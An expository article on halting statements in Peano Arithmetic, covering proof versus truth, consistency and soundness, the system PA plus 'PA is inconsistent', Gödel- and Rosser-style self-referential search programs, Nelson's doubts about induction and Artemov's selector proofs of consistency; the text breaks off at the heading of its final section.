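# True halting statements that an agent cannot settle: limited proof systems, unsound proof systems and fallible agents

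## Halting programs, proof and truth in Peano Arithmetic

A halting statement is a claim that a particular computer program eventually stops or that it runs forever. Every such statement is either true or false, but if some program reproduces an agent's answers exactly, there is a program about which the agent gives the wrong answer or none. The agent may be a formal proof system or a piece of software. It may also be a person if a program could reproduce that person's answers, but philosophers dispute whether one could.

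Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that formal systems of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statements, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the theorem that no mechanical method decides, for every program, whether it halts. People who apply these theorems to reasoners usually have to assume the reasoners make no mistakes. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) drops that assumption. Its model instead requires an agent's proofs to be formal proofs in a system that extends Peano Arithmetic (PA) and meets some further conditions. PA consists of the usual axioms and rules for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

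### Turing machines and their codes

A Turing machine works on a tape, a strip of cells that extends as far as the computation needs. In the version used in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, each cell is either blank or holds a stroke. The machine has a head that stands on one cell, and it is always in one of finitely many states, q0, q1, q2 and so on. At each step it reads the cell, leaves a blank or a stroke there, moves one cell left or right and enters its next state. A finite table lists these actions for combinations of state and symbol, and the machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no entry.

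One of the textbook's small examples has four entries:

- in q0 on a stroke: erase it, move right, go to q1;
- in q0 on a blank: write a stroke, move right, go to q2;
- in q1 on a stroke: erase it, move right, go to q0;
- in q1 on a blank: write a stroke, move right, go to q0.

There are no entries for q2, so the machine halts there. It leaves one stroke behind if the tape held an even number of strokes and two if the number was odd. Starting on two strokes, in cells 0 and 1, it takes three steps:

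| Step | State | Head on cell | Cells that hold a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | q1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | q0 | 2 | none |
| 3 | q2 | 3 | 2 |

Each row is a configuration: the state, the position of the head and the content of the tape at one moment. The whole list is the run. If we change the second entry so that the machine goes back to q0 instead of to q2, it never halts on any tape, because no entry leads to q2 any more.

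According to the Church–Turing thesis, which logicians generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. So from here on, "program" means a Turing machine with a fixed starting tape. Every program either halts or runs forever.

A table is finite, so one can write it as a string of symbols and then as a number. The textbook's scheme uses i+1 strokes for state qi, one stroke for "blank" and for "left", and two for "stroke" and for "right". The first entry in the list above then becomes 1 11 1 11 11. Turing saw that a single universal machine can take such a code and an input, and simulate the coded machine on that input step by step. Programs can therefore take programs as data, including copies of themselves.

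### Formal proof

The language of PA has a symbol 0 for zero, a symbol s for "the next number after", the signs + and ×, the equals sign, variables and the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "if … then", "for every"). The number 3 appears as s(s(s(0))), which logicians call its numeral. Two axioms govern s: different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of anything. Four more govern addition and multiplication:

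- x + 0 = x
- x + s(y) = s(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × s(y) = (x × y) + x

The rest of PA's strength comes from induction. For any property that a formula of the language expresses, if 0 has the property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. This gives one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms. That causes no trouble in practice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, checking whether a sentence is an induction axiom is a routine mechanical task.

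A formal proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. Here is the core of a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The second addition axiom gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0). The first gives s(0) + 0 = s(0). Substituting the second equation into the first gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)). A computer can check every line by its shape alone, without using the meanings of the symbols.

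Sentences and proofs have code numbers too. In Gödel's scheme, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents it, the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 5, so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers are used as exponents of the first three primes, giving the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising 2430 recovers the sentence. A list of sentences gets a number in the same way, with the sentences' codes as exponents, so the list whose only line is "0 = 0" has the code 2²⁴³⁰, a number of 732 digits. This coding turns statements about proofs and programs into statements about numbers, the only kind PA can express.

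A machine can check proofs, so it can also search for them. Charlesworth describes a Turing machine that takes the code of any sentence, works through all possible proofs in PA, and halts if and only if it finds a proof of that sentence.

### Truth is a different matter from proof

A sentence of PA is true or false only under an interpretation. In the standard interpretation, the variables range over the natural numbers, + means addition, × means multiplication, and s(x) means x plus one. A sentence is called true if it is correct under this interpretation. For each sentence, either it or its negation is true, whether or not anybody has proved either.

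A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if every arithmetical statement it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Charlesworth assumes, as most mathematicians do, that PA is sound, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths. He adds that this assumption is about PA and does not imply that the people or machines who use PA are infallible.

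### Turning "this program halts" into arithmetic

A program halts if and only if it has a finished run like the one in the table above. So we can state the claim that a program P halts as the claim that some number r codes a finished run of P. This means that r codes a list of configurations where the first is P's starting configuration, each later one follows from the one before by P's table, and P's table has no entry for the last.

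PA's language has no symbol for powers, so the coding by prime exponents is awkward to express in it. Gödel got around this by letting one number stand for the list of remainders it leaves when divided by each of a series of divisors. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that, for any list, some number leaves exactly those remainders if the divisors are suitably chosen. Remainders are easy to describe with + and × alone: z is the remainder when x is divided by m if z is less than m and x = (m × q) + z for some q no greater than x.

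That last phrase, "for some q no greater than x", puts a limit on q. Every "for some" and "for every" inside the description of a finished run can carry such a limit, so anyone given a particular r could check the description by going through finitely many cases. Only the opening words, "there is a number r", have no limit. The non-halting claim for P is the negation of the halting claim: for every number r, r does not code a finished run of P.

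Charlesworth uses a formula of this sort, HLT(S, P), for a machine S whose input is a coded question about a machine P. The formula is true exactly if S halts on that input, and it is provable in PA under the same condition. The second property is surprising because a true arithmetical formula is not always provable in PA.

### Why PA proves every true halting claim

Suppose P halts. Its run is then a finite list, coded by some number r. To prove in PA that P halts, one substitutes the numeral for r into the formula describing a finished run of P and proves the resulting sentence. This proof needs only three kinds of fact.

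PA proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers by repeating the steps that gave 1 + 1 = 2. It also proves that different numerals stand for different numbers. For example, if 2 were equal to 5, taking one s at a time off both sides would leave 0 = 3, which is impossible because 3 is a successor and 0 is not. For limited searches, PA proves that a number no greater than n is 0 or 1 or 2 and so on up to n, which reduces any statement about "every x up to n" to n + 1 statements about particular numbers. By combining these facts, PA proves every correct statement whose searches all have limits, and refutes every incorrect one. So it proves that r codes a finished run of P, and then, by one step of ordinary logic, that "there is a number that codes a finished run of P".

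For the machine in the table, the proof consists of checking that row 0 is the starting configuration, that the three moves from row 0 to row 3 agree with the four entries, and that q2 has no entry. This doesn't require induction. Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system that logicians often use, also proves every true halting claim. It drops induction and adds little more than the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor.

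"Proves" here means that a finite proof exists, however long. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* mentions a Turing machine with six states that starts on a blank tape and prints 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑10)) strokes before it halts, where 2↑↑10 is a tower of ten twos, each the exponent of the one below it. No one could write out that run, or the proof that reproduces it step by step. A much shorter proof may exist, but the argument above does not give one.

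Non-halting claims are harder to prove. If P never halts, then PA can prove of 0 that it does not code a finished run of P, and likewise of 1, of 2 and of each further number. But a proof must be finite, so it cannot combine these infinitely many proofs and needs a general argument that covers every number. For the altered machine from earlier, there is an easy argument by induction. The machine starts in q0, and if it is in q0 or q1 at one step, the table sends it to q0 or q1 at the next, so it never reaches a state without entries. For a program with less regular behaviour, PA may have no such argument. Since PA proves every true halting claim, any true statement about whether a program halts that PA cannot prove is a non-halting claim.

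### Goldbach's conjecture as a halting question

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on by adding every pair of smaller primes, and halt when it finds an even number that no pair adds up to. The program runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Charlesworth, who listed the conjecture as unsolved in 2014, uses it to show that some questions about halting matter a good deal to mathematicians.

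If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program that searches for a counterexample halts, and PA proves that it halts. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but PA may or may not prove this. Showing that PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture would establish that it is true, because PA would refute it if it were false.

The same treatment works for Fermat's Last Theorem, using a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2. Fermat asserted in 1637 that there are none, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Charlesworth notes that Fermat gave the right answer about that program but published no proof, so the answer alone does not show that he could deduce it. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, does not fit the pattern so directly, because no single discovery that a search program might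 make would refute it.

### The three theorems

The halting theorem is that no Turing machine can take the code of every Turing machine and every input for it, and always stop with the correct answer to whether that machine halts on that input. The problem is trivial for one fixed machine and one fixed input, since either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Half of the general task is also possible, because a universal machine can simulate the program in question and report a halt when one occurs, but it gives no answer while the simulation is still running.

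Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, whose axioms and rules a computer can check. J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936 to show that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement in its language neither proved nor refuted. Robinson arithmetic is enough, but addition without multiplication is not. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a system for addition alone that proves or refutes every statement in its language. Gödel's argument also gives a procedure for constructing the unproved statement from a description of the system. The theorem always concerns one system, and another system can prove the missing statement trivially by taking it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common misreading that the theorem produces a truth no one can prove by any means.

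The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. PA has enough arithmetic, and its consistency is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. The program searches through all the proofs in PA for a proof of 0 = 1 and halts if it finds one. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the program runs forever if and only if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, the claim that the program never halts is therefore true, but PA does not prove it. A person who accepts that PA is sound can conclude that the program never halts, because a sound system does not prove 0 = 1. PA cannot reproduce this argument because its axioms do not provide the premise that PA is sound.

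## Deciding what to assume about a proof system

The conclusion that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts does not need the premise that PA is sound. Consistency is enough. Other conclusions about halting need more than consistency but less than soundness. For a formal system that contains PA, the assumptions to choose from are, from weakest to strongest:

- The system is consistent.
- The system is sound for halting claims: whenever it proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Logicians call this Sigma-1-soundness.
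- The system is sound.

A sound proof system is also sound for halting claims, because halting claims are arithmetical statements. A system that is sound for halting claims is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including the claim that some program that runs forever halts. Neither implication holds in reverse.

### What consistency guarantees

If a consistent system contains PA, every non-halting claim it proves is true, even if some of its axioms are false. Suppose such a system S proves that a program P never halts. If P did halt, PA would prove that it halts, because PA proves every true halting claim. S contains PA, so S would prove this too and would be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, P never halts.

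Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, describes it as an open problem whether PA proves Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a stronger system such as set theory proves the theorem, that system's consistency is enough to guarantee that the search for a counterexample never halts, whether or not all its axioms are true.

The same argument does not work for halting claims. Suppose S proves that P halts, although P runs forever. S would contradict itself only if it also proved that P never halts, and this is the kind of truth that PA can fail to prove. Cheng states this difference formally. A system containing PA proves that its own consistency is equivalent to the truth of all the non-halting claims it proves. The truth of all the halting claims it proves is equivalent to a stronger condition called 1-consistency. A system is 1-consistent if it never proves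 that some number has a mechanically checkable property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property.

### PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

The standard example of a consistent system that proves a false halting claim is PA\*, which is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". The contradiction search is the program that looks through all PA proofs for a proof of 0 = 1. The extra axiom is the claim that this program halts, which is false if PA is consistent.

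PA\* is nevertheless consistent if PA is. If PA\* were inconsistent, the axioms of PA together with "the contradiction search halts" would lead to a contradiction, so PA alone would prove that the search never halts, which is equivalent to PA being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA does not prove this.

In *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Solovay (2004) used PA\* to answer someone who asked whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. The questioner doubted that PA is consistent, so Solovay added that Robinson arithmetic can replace PA in the example. The argument then needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, a cautious system that many logicians treat as the standard for reasoning that avoids infinite objects.

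PA\* proves many other false halting claims. PA proves that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA\* proves that PA proves every sentence. For example, PA\* proves that a search through the PA proofs for a proof of 1 + 1 = 3 will halt. It also proves that PA\* itself is inconsistent, since every proof in PA is also a proof in PA\*. PA\* therefore becomes inconsistent if we add the true axiom "PA\* is consistent", but stays consistent if we add the false axiom "PA\* is inconsistent". A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2016) describes this odd result for systems of this kind.

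Running the contradiction search cannot expose the error, because no finite run can refute a false claim that a program halts. Only a false claim that a program never halts can be refuted this way, when the program halts. Suppose the search has checked the first million candidates and none is a proof of 0 = 1. PA\* contains PA, so it also proves that none of these candidates is a proof of 0 = 1, and it proves that the search will end at some later candidate. The result therefore does not conflict with anything PA\* proves, and the same is true after any number of candidates.

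The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng uses the technical name for this, omega-inconsistency, which means that the system proves that some number has a certain property but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. The blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* calls a system that wrongly proves its own inconsistency a "self-hating theory".

A system can also be sound for halting claims and still be unsound. Take PA plus the axiom "PA proves some false halting claim", and assume that PA is sound, so that this axiom is false. Suppose the new system proves that P halts although P runs forever. Then PA proves that if P never halts, PA is sound for halting claims. Now consider a further system V, which is PA plus the true axiom "P never halts". V is sound, and it proves that PA is sound for halting claims. V can then argue as follows:

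1. If V is inconsistent, PA proves that P halts.
2. PA is sound for halting claims, so P halts.
3. But P never halts, so V is consistent.

V would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent system. So the new system proves no false halting claims, although one of its axioms is false.

The way an incompleteness proof constructs its unprovable statement determines which of the three assumptions it needs. Most mathematicians would grant all three for PA.

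### Why most mathematicians think PA is sound

Charlesworth gives the simplest reason to assume that PA is sound: its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth. Induction, for example, seems right because we can reach every natural number from 0 by adding one finitely many times, so if 0 has a property and each step preserves it, every natural number has it.

This can be made into a formal proof in set theory. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow (2018) describes the steps: construct the set of natural numbers, show that it satisfies every axiom of PA, and conclude that PA is consistent because no structure can both have a property and lack it. The same proof shows that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true of the natural numbers. Chow adds that axioms much weaker than those of standard set theory are enough. He thinks the proof is as rigorous,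 by ordinary mathematical standards, as showing that the axioms for an algebraically closed field are consistent by pointing to the complex numbers.

Some people still find the proof unsatisfying because it assumes that an infinite set exists. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might find an inconsistency in PA. Chow reports that one of his points was that no program can decide in general which properties the natural numbers have. If somebody presented proofs of both a statement and its negation, we might have no way to check which is true of the numbers, so perhaps the statement has no definite meaning.

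This worry is strongest for statements that alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". A halting claim has just one unlimited "there is". The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, alternates once. PA allows induction for formulas with any number of alternations, and according to Chow the set-theoretic proof relies on all of these formulas being meaningful. Someone who doubts that they are all meaningful can still be confident that PA is sound for halting claims, but would need another reason for that confidence.

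Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof of the 1930s assumes less about infinity. It uses primitive recursive arithmetic and one additional principle about the ordinals below epsilon-zero. Chow describes these ordinals without mentioning infinite sets. A list is either empty, written [], or a finite row of other lists. Lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by comparing the items at the first place where they differ. If one list runs out first, it is the smaller. An ordinal is a list whose items are themselves ordinals and never increase from left to right. The smallest are [], [[]], [[],[]] and so on, and [[[]]] is larger than all of these.

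The principle is that no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. From ω, for example, the first step down must lead to a row of empty lists. The row can be of any finite length, but each later step shortens it, so a row of a million lists allows at most a million more steps. Ordinals with deeper nesting allow much longer descents, and Chow proves by induction on the depth that these also end.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this step would produce an endlessly decreasing sequence of ordinals, and Gentzen's argument assumes that no such sequence exists.

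Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of PA's consistency in PA or in any part of PA. Chow points out that a system that proves PA's consistency need not be stronger than PA, so the theorem does not make all such proofs circular. Gentzen's system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, because it lacks most of PA's induction axioms but has a principle that PA cannot prove. Baez (2011) says in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that if PA turned out to be inconsistent, Gentzen's only mistake would have been to use an inconsistent system himself.

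So Gentzen's proof gives people a reason to believe that PA is consistent if they find his principle more obvious than induction for complicated formulas. It gives less support for soundness, because it shows only that PA is consistent, and PA\* is consistent too.

### Nelson's case against induction

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, thought PA might be inconsistent. In a talk called *Hilbert's Mistake*, he argued that David Hilbert, who set out in the 1920s to prove mathematics consistent, should instead have asked whether it is consistent. Nelson's objection to induction starts from the difference between numerals, such as s(s(s(0))), and numbers.

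If 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, we can prove that 3 has it by starting from 0 and applying the second premise three times. The same method works for any other numeral, so, as Nelson (2015) observes in *Elements*, nobody needs an induction axiom for numerals. PA asserts induction for all numbers, and this usual defence of induction extends to all numbers only if every number is the value of some numeral. Nelson called that assumption the "finitary credo". The language of PA cannot express it, and the precise version refers to the completed set of natural numbers, which Nelson did not accept.

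Nelson had a similar objection to very large powers. PA proves that the tower 2↑↑10 has a value, and the rules for calculating it are simple. But to say that the calculation ends in a numeral, one has to say how many steps it takes, and the only practical way to write that number is with another expression of the same sort. He considered this circular. He stressed that he was not claiming such numbers are too large to exist.

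In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that PA, and even a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic, is inconsistent. The proof used a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has a limit L such that the system cannot prove, of any particular number, that the shortest program printing it is longer than L. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found an error, and Tao explained his objection in the comments under Baez's post. L depends on the system, because it has to exceed the length of a program that checks the system's proofs. Nelson had used a single L for many restricted versions of one system, each allowing only proofs up to a certain complexity. A program that checks proofs for a restricted version must contain a description of the restriction, so it can be longer than the program for the whole system, and then L is too small. Nelson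 defended his argument in two replies, then withdrew his claim on 1 October.

Nelson went back to work and by March 2013 was confident that he had corrected the error. In *Elements*, the unfinished book published after his death, he still aims to show that PA is inconsistent. *Formalism 25* (2025) objects to a description of Nelson as believing that PA is inconsistent, saying that he only suspected it except while he thought he had a proof.

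The failure of this proof does not answer Nelson's objection to induction. Chow replies to doubters that every consistency proof assumes something, and that one can always ask for a proof of the assumption. At some point one has to accept a principle without proof, and most mathematicians find the natural numbers clear enough to stop there. He also notes that even asking whether PA is consistent means talking about strings of symbols of any length. Nelson could agree with that, because he accepted that one can always write a longer numeral. But he rejected treating the numerals as a finished collection about which every statement is true or false.

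So the choice is partly about how much to accept. Nelson gives a reason to think the usual defence of induction is circular, but no example of a false statement that PA proves. Anyone who holds that every program either halts or runs forever already accepts that some statements about all numbers are definitely true or false, which is part of what Nelson doubted. Extending this to every formula of PA is a further step, though it seems small to most mathematicians. Someone who won't take it can still accept results of the form "if PA is consistent, then …".

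### Artemov's proof of consistency inside PA

The set-theoretic proof and Gentzen's proof both use principles that PA lacks. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is not expressed as a single sentence. Consistency means that no finite list of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1. Since each list has a code number, one can also express consistency as an infinite series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. Artemov calls such a series a serial property.

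If PA is consistent, each of these statements is true and needs only a finite check, so PA proves each one. By itself this means little, because it does not show that the checks always come out the right way. Artemov therefore asks for what he calls a selector proof, which has two parts:

- a program s, the selector, that turns any number n into a PA proof of the statement about n;
- a single PA proof that s succeeds for every number.

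His selector relies on partial definitions of truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of PA defines truth for all formulas of PA. But for each level of complexity, roughly the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", some formula defines truth for the formulas up to that level. Given a proof in PA, the selector finds a level high enough for all its lines and then goes through them in order. PA proves that each axiom used is true in the sense of that level and that each rule preserves this kind of truth, so it proves that every line is true in this sense. PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines.

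The level depends on the proof. If one definition worked for all proofs at once, PA would prove the single sentence stating its own consistency, which it cannot do by Gödel's second theorem (Artemov 2020, *The Provability of Consistency*).

It helps to put the two statements next to each other:

- Gödel's sentence: for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- Artemov's theorem: for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

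PA proves Artemov's theorem but not Gödel's sentence. To get from one to the other, PA would need the principle that, for all x together, whatever it proves about x in this way is true. PA can prove the statement for any particular number. For 7, it computes s(7), which is itself a PA proof of the statement about 7. It could prove the statement for all numbers at once if the selector's proofs used a fixed finite set of axioms, because PA proves that each finite set of its axioms leads only to truths. But Artemov's selector needs induction for more and more complicated formulas, so no finite set is enough. His result therefore does not contradict Gödel's theorem, which he accepts. He rejects the common conclusion that no system can formalise a proof of its own consistency.

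Artemov also argues that Gödel's sentence is stronger than consistency. Since PA\* is consistent, some structure satisfies its axioms. That structure contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further elements. One of these satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no actual proof. He concludes that PA fails to prove Gödel's sentence only because its language cannot exclude such elements. But in the standard interpretation, the variables range only over the natural numbers, so Gödel's sentence is true exactly if PA is consistent. The disagreement is over what should count as a proof of consistency in PA, not over whether PA is consistent.

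Such a proof may not give anyone a reason to trust PA. The logic course notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* point out that an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency, since it proves everything. Artemov describes a selector that raises the same problem. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a PA proof. If so, it uses the contradiction to prove that n does not code such a proof. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but that is no evidence that PA is consistent.

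Artemov answers that a selector proof must formalise a genuine informal argument, as his own does and the trivial one does not. He adds that logicians already need this kind of judgement to reject artificial consistency sentences that PA proves. That is a fair point, but it means that any conviction has to come from the informal argument, which uses the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas of every complexity. The formal part settles little, as PA\* shows. PA\* proves its own extra axiom, so it also proves that this axiom is true in the sense of each high enough level, and Artemov's construction then gives a selector proof in PA\* that PA\* is consistent. Yet PA\* also proves the single sentence that PA\* is inconsistent.

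Nelson used almost the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. He noted that PA proves, for each level, that no proof of a contradiction stays within that level, but that PA, if consistent, does not prove this for all levels at once. He took this as a sign that one cannot simply treat numbers as numerals.

Selector proofs also do not let PA prove any new sentence, so PA still does not prove that the contradiction search never halts. PA also cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", as Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently noticed. Artemov's 2020 paper draws a consequence for halting claims. If PA is sound, no number codes a PA proof that the contradiction search halts, and PA proves this of each number separately. But the whole series has no selector proof. So even by Artemov's standard, PA proves that it is consistent but does not prove that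 it avoids this false halting claim.

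## Constructing a true statement that a proof system cannot prove

It takes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to show that PA does not prove that the contradiction search runs forever. A slightly different search program gives another true statement of this kind that PA cannot prove, and the argument takes only a few lines and yields the second theorem as a consequence. The method works for any proof system S that contains PA and whose proofs a program can check.

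### A program that searches for a proof about itself

The program, G, looks through all the proofs in S for a proof of "G never halts", and halts if it finds one. This sounds circular, because G has to work with a sentence about G. UNC's *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a handout for a computer science course, avoids the circle in two steps:

1. Write a machine D that starts with a number m on its tape. D forms the sentence "the machine with code m never halts when it starts on m". It then checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if it reaches a number that codes an S-proof of that sentence.
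2. D has a code too, d. Start D on d.

G is D started on d. It searches for an S-proof of "the machine with code d never halts when it starts on d". The machine with code d is D, so this sentence means that G never halts. D's table does not have to contain d, because its instructions use whatever number is on the tape.

Michel (2004), in *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, uses the recursion theorem to get a version that starts on a blank tape. The theorem guarantees that, for any mechanical rule that turns programs into programs, some program behaves exactly like the one the rule turns it into. Michel's rule turns a program x into a program that searches for a proof that x never halts.

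Only the part of D that checks proofs depends on S, so a program can take a proof checker for any such system and write out the matching G.

### Where the argument uses each assumption

1. Suppose S proves "G never halts".
2. Some number codes that proof. G's search reaches this number, so G halts.
3. PA proves every true halting claim, and S contains PA, so S proves "G halts".
4. S now proves both a statement and its negation. This is impossible if S is consistent, so a consistent S does not prove "G never halts". (Consistency used.)
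5. G halts only if it finds a proof of "G never halts". There is no such proof, so G runs forever. "G never halts" is therefore true, and S does not prove it.
6. "G halts" is a false halting claim, so S does not prove that either if S is sound for halting claims. (Soundness for halting claims used.)

The UNC handout assumes that S is sound, which shortens the argument. If S proved "G never halts", the statement would be true, yet G would find the proof and halt. Consistency is also enough, because a consistent system that contains PA proves no false non-halting claims.

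Consistency is not enough for step 6. Suppose S is PA\*, the consistent system with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", and G is built for it. PA\* proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that a PA\*-proof of "G never halts" exists, that G will find it, and that G will halt. All of this is false, but no contradiction follows, because G searches only for a proof of "G never halts" and a proof of "G halts" does not affect that search.

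### Rosser's change

Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's theorem removes the need for the extra assumption. In terms of programs, his idea is to make the program respond to both kinds of proof. The program R goes through the S-proofs in the order of their codes:

- if it comes to a proof of "R never halts", it halts;
- if it comes to a proof of "R halts", it enters a loop that has no exit.

Suppose S is consistent and proves "R never halts". Then S has no proof of "R halts", so R reaches the proof of "R never halts" and halts. Since "R halts" is a true halting claim, PA proves it, and so does S. This contradicts the assumption that S is consistent.

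Suppose instead that S is consistent and proves "R halts". Then R finds that proof and enters the loop. PA can check the finite run up to the loop and prove by induction that R never leaves it, as with the altered machine that only moves between q0 and q1. So S also proves "R never halts", which again makes it inconsistent. A consistent S therefore proves neither claim, and R searches forever.

PA\* proves neither "R halts" nor "R never halts" for its own R. It proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that both sentences have proofs and R's search will end. But R halts only if the proof of "R never halts" comes first, and PA\* does not prove that this proof comes first.

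The table gives the results of building G and R for the system in each row. A system that is unsound but still sound for halting claims gives the same results as a sound one.

| System S | What S proves about G | What G does | What S proves about R | What R does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | neither claim | runs forever | neither claim | runs forever |
| PA\*, if PA is consistent | "G halts" only | runs forever | neither claim | runs forever |
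| Inconsistent | both claims | halts | both claims | halts or loops, depending on which proof comes first |

### Why trust in S is not a proof in S

If S is inconsistent, "G never halts" is false. So the argument proves only that if S is consistent, G never halts. Anyone who concludes that "G never halts" is true must also believe that S is consistent.

S also proves the conditional. Step 3 is the difficult part, because S has to prove the general fact that if G halts, then S proves that it halts. *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits the formal proof of a fact of this kind, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages. PA is strong enough to prove the conditional, but Robinson arithmetic is not.

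The second incompleteness theorem follows. If S proved its own consistency, then by the conditional it would also prove "G never halts", which a consistent S does not do. The converse is easier to prove. If G never halts, there is a sentence that S does not prove, so S is consistent. PA proves both directions, so it proves that "G never halts" is equivalent to the consistency of S, and that G halts if and only if a search for a contradiction in S halts.

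Michel presents both programs and a third that searches for a proof of Gödel's original unprovable sentence. He remarks that the more complicated the sentence a machine tries to prove, the more elementary the theorems needed to show that the machine works as intended. The contradiction search looks for a proof of something as simple as 0 = 1, but the argument about it relies on the second incompleteness theorem. G looks for a proof of a sentence about G itself, and the argument about it uses only the steps above.

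The belief that S is consistent has to come from something other than a proof in S. For PA, it might come from the set-theoretic proof or from Gentzen's. A stronger system can prove "G never halts", but this is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts S. *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise on why a consistency proof in a stronger system would hardly reassure people who doubt the consistency of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory including the axiom of choice.

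The UNC handout ends by remarking that people can get outside any fixed system and produce a true statement that the system does not prove, which seems to indicate that people do not reason within a fixed system. But the handout's proof assumes that the system, S, is sound. A person who cannot justify assuming that S is sound, or at least consistent, can conclude only that the statement is true if S is consistent, and S proves that conditional too.

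### Why no program can list exactly what PA fails to prove

If PA is consistent and G is built for PA, then PA cannot prove "G never halts". A program can print any number of such statements, but no program can print all of them and nothing else.

The reason is that such a program would solve the halting problem. The forum user cousin_it gives the main step in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*. A provability oracle would correctly determine, for any sentence, whether PA proves it. We could then find out whether a program P halts by asking the oracle whether PA proves that P halts.

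- If the answer is yes, P halts, because PA is sound for halting claims.
- If the answer is no, P never halts, because PA would have proved it if P did halt.

The method checks only whether PA proves that a program halts, so it does not need PA to prove that a program never halts. This answers one reader's objection that PA cannot decide for every program whether it halts, which the reader illustrated with the contradiction search. If PA is sound, it does not prove that the search halts, so the method answers no, which is correct because the search never halts.

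Another commenter pointed out that the method fails if PA is inconsistent, since the oracle would then answer yes to every question. A reader worked out that PA need not be fully sound, as long as it proves no false halting claim and proves every correct statement about a particular finite run.

No program can list exactly the sentences that PA fails to prove. If one could, we could run it alongside a program that goes through all the proofs and lists exactly the sentences that PA does prove. Every sentence would eventually appear in one list or the other, so the two programs together would form a computable provability oracle, which the halting theorem rules out.

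With an idea like Rosser's, consistency alone is enough. Suppose a program could decide, for a consistent system S that contains PA, which sentences S proves. Then a program Q could use it to check whether S proves "Q halts", enter an infinite loop if the answer is yes, and halt if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, PA proves that Q loops forever, so S proves both that Q halts and that it doesn't, and is inconsistent. If the answer is no, Q halts, so PA and S prove that it halts, and the answer was wrong. So even for PA\*, which the oracle method cannot handle, no program lists exactly the unprovable sentences.

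The oracle argument also works in reverse. Given a device that decides whether programs halt, we can find out whether PA proves a sentence by asking whether a search for a PA proof of it halts. Deciding which sentences PA proves is therefore as hard as solving the halting problem. As cousin_it points out, an oracle for PA is also an oracle for ZFC, even though ZFC proves many things that PA does not. To find out whether ZFC proves a sentence, we can ask the PA oracle whether PA proves that a search for a ZFC proof of it halts.

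### The general form of the theorem

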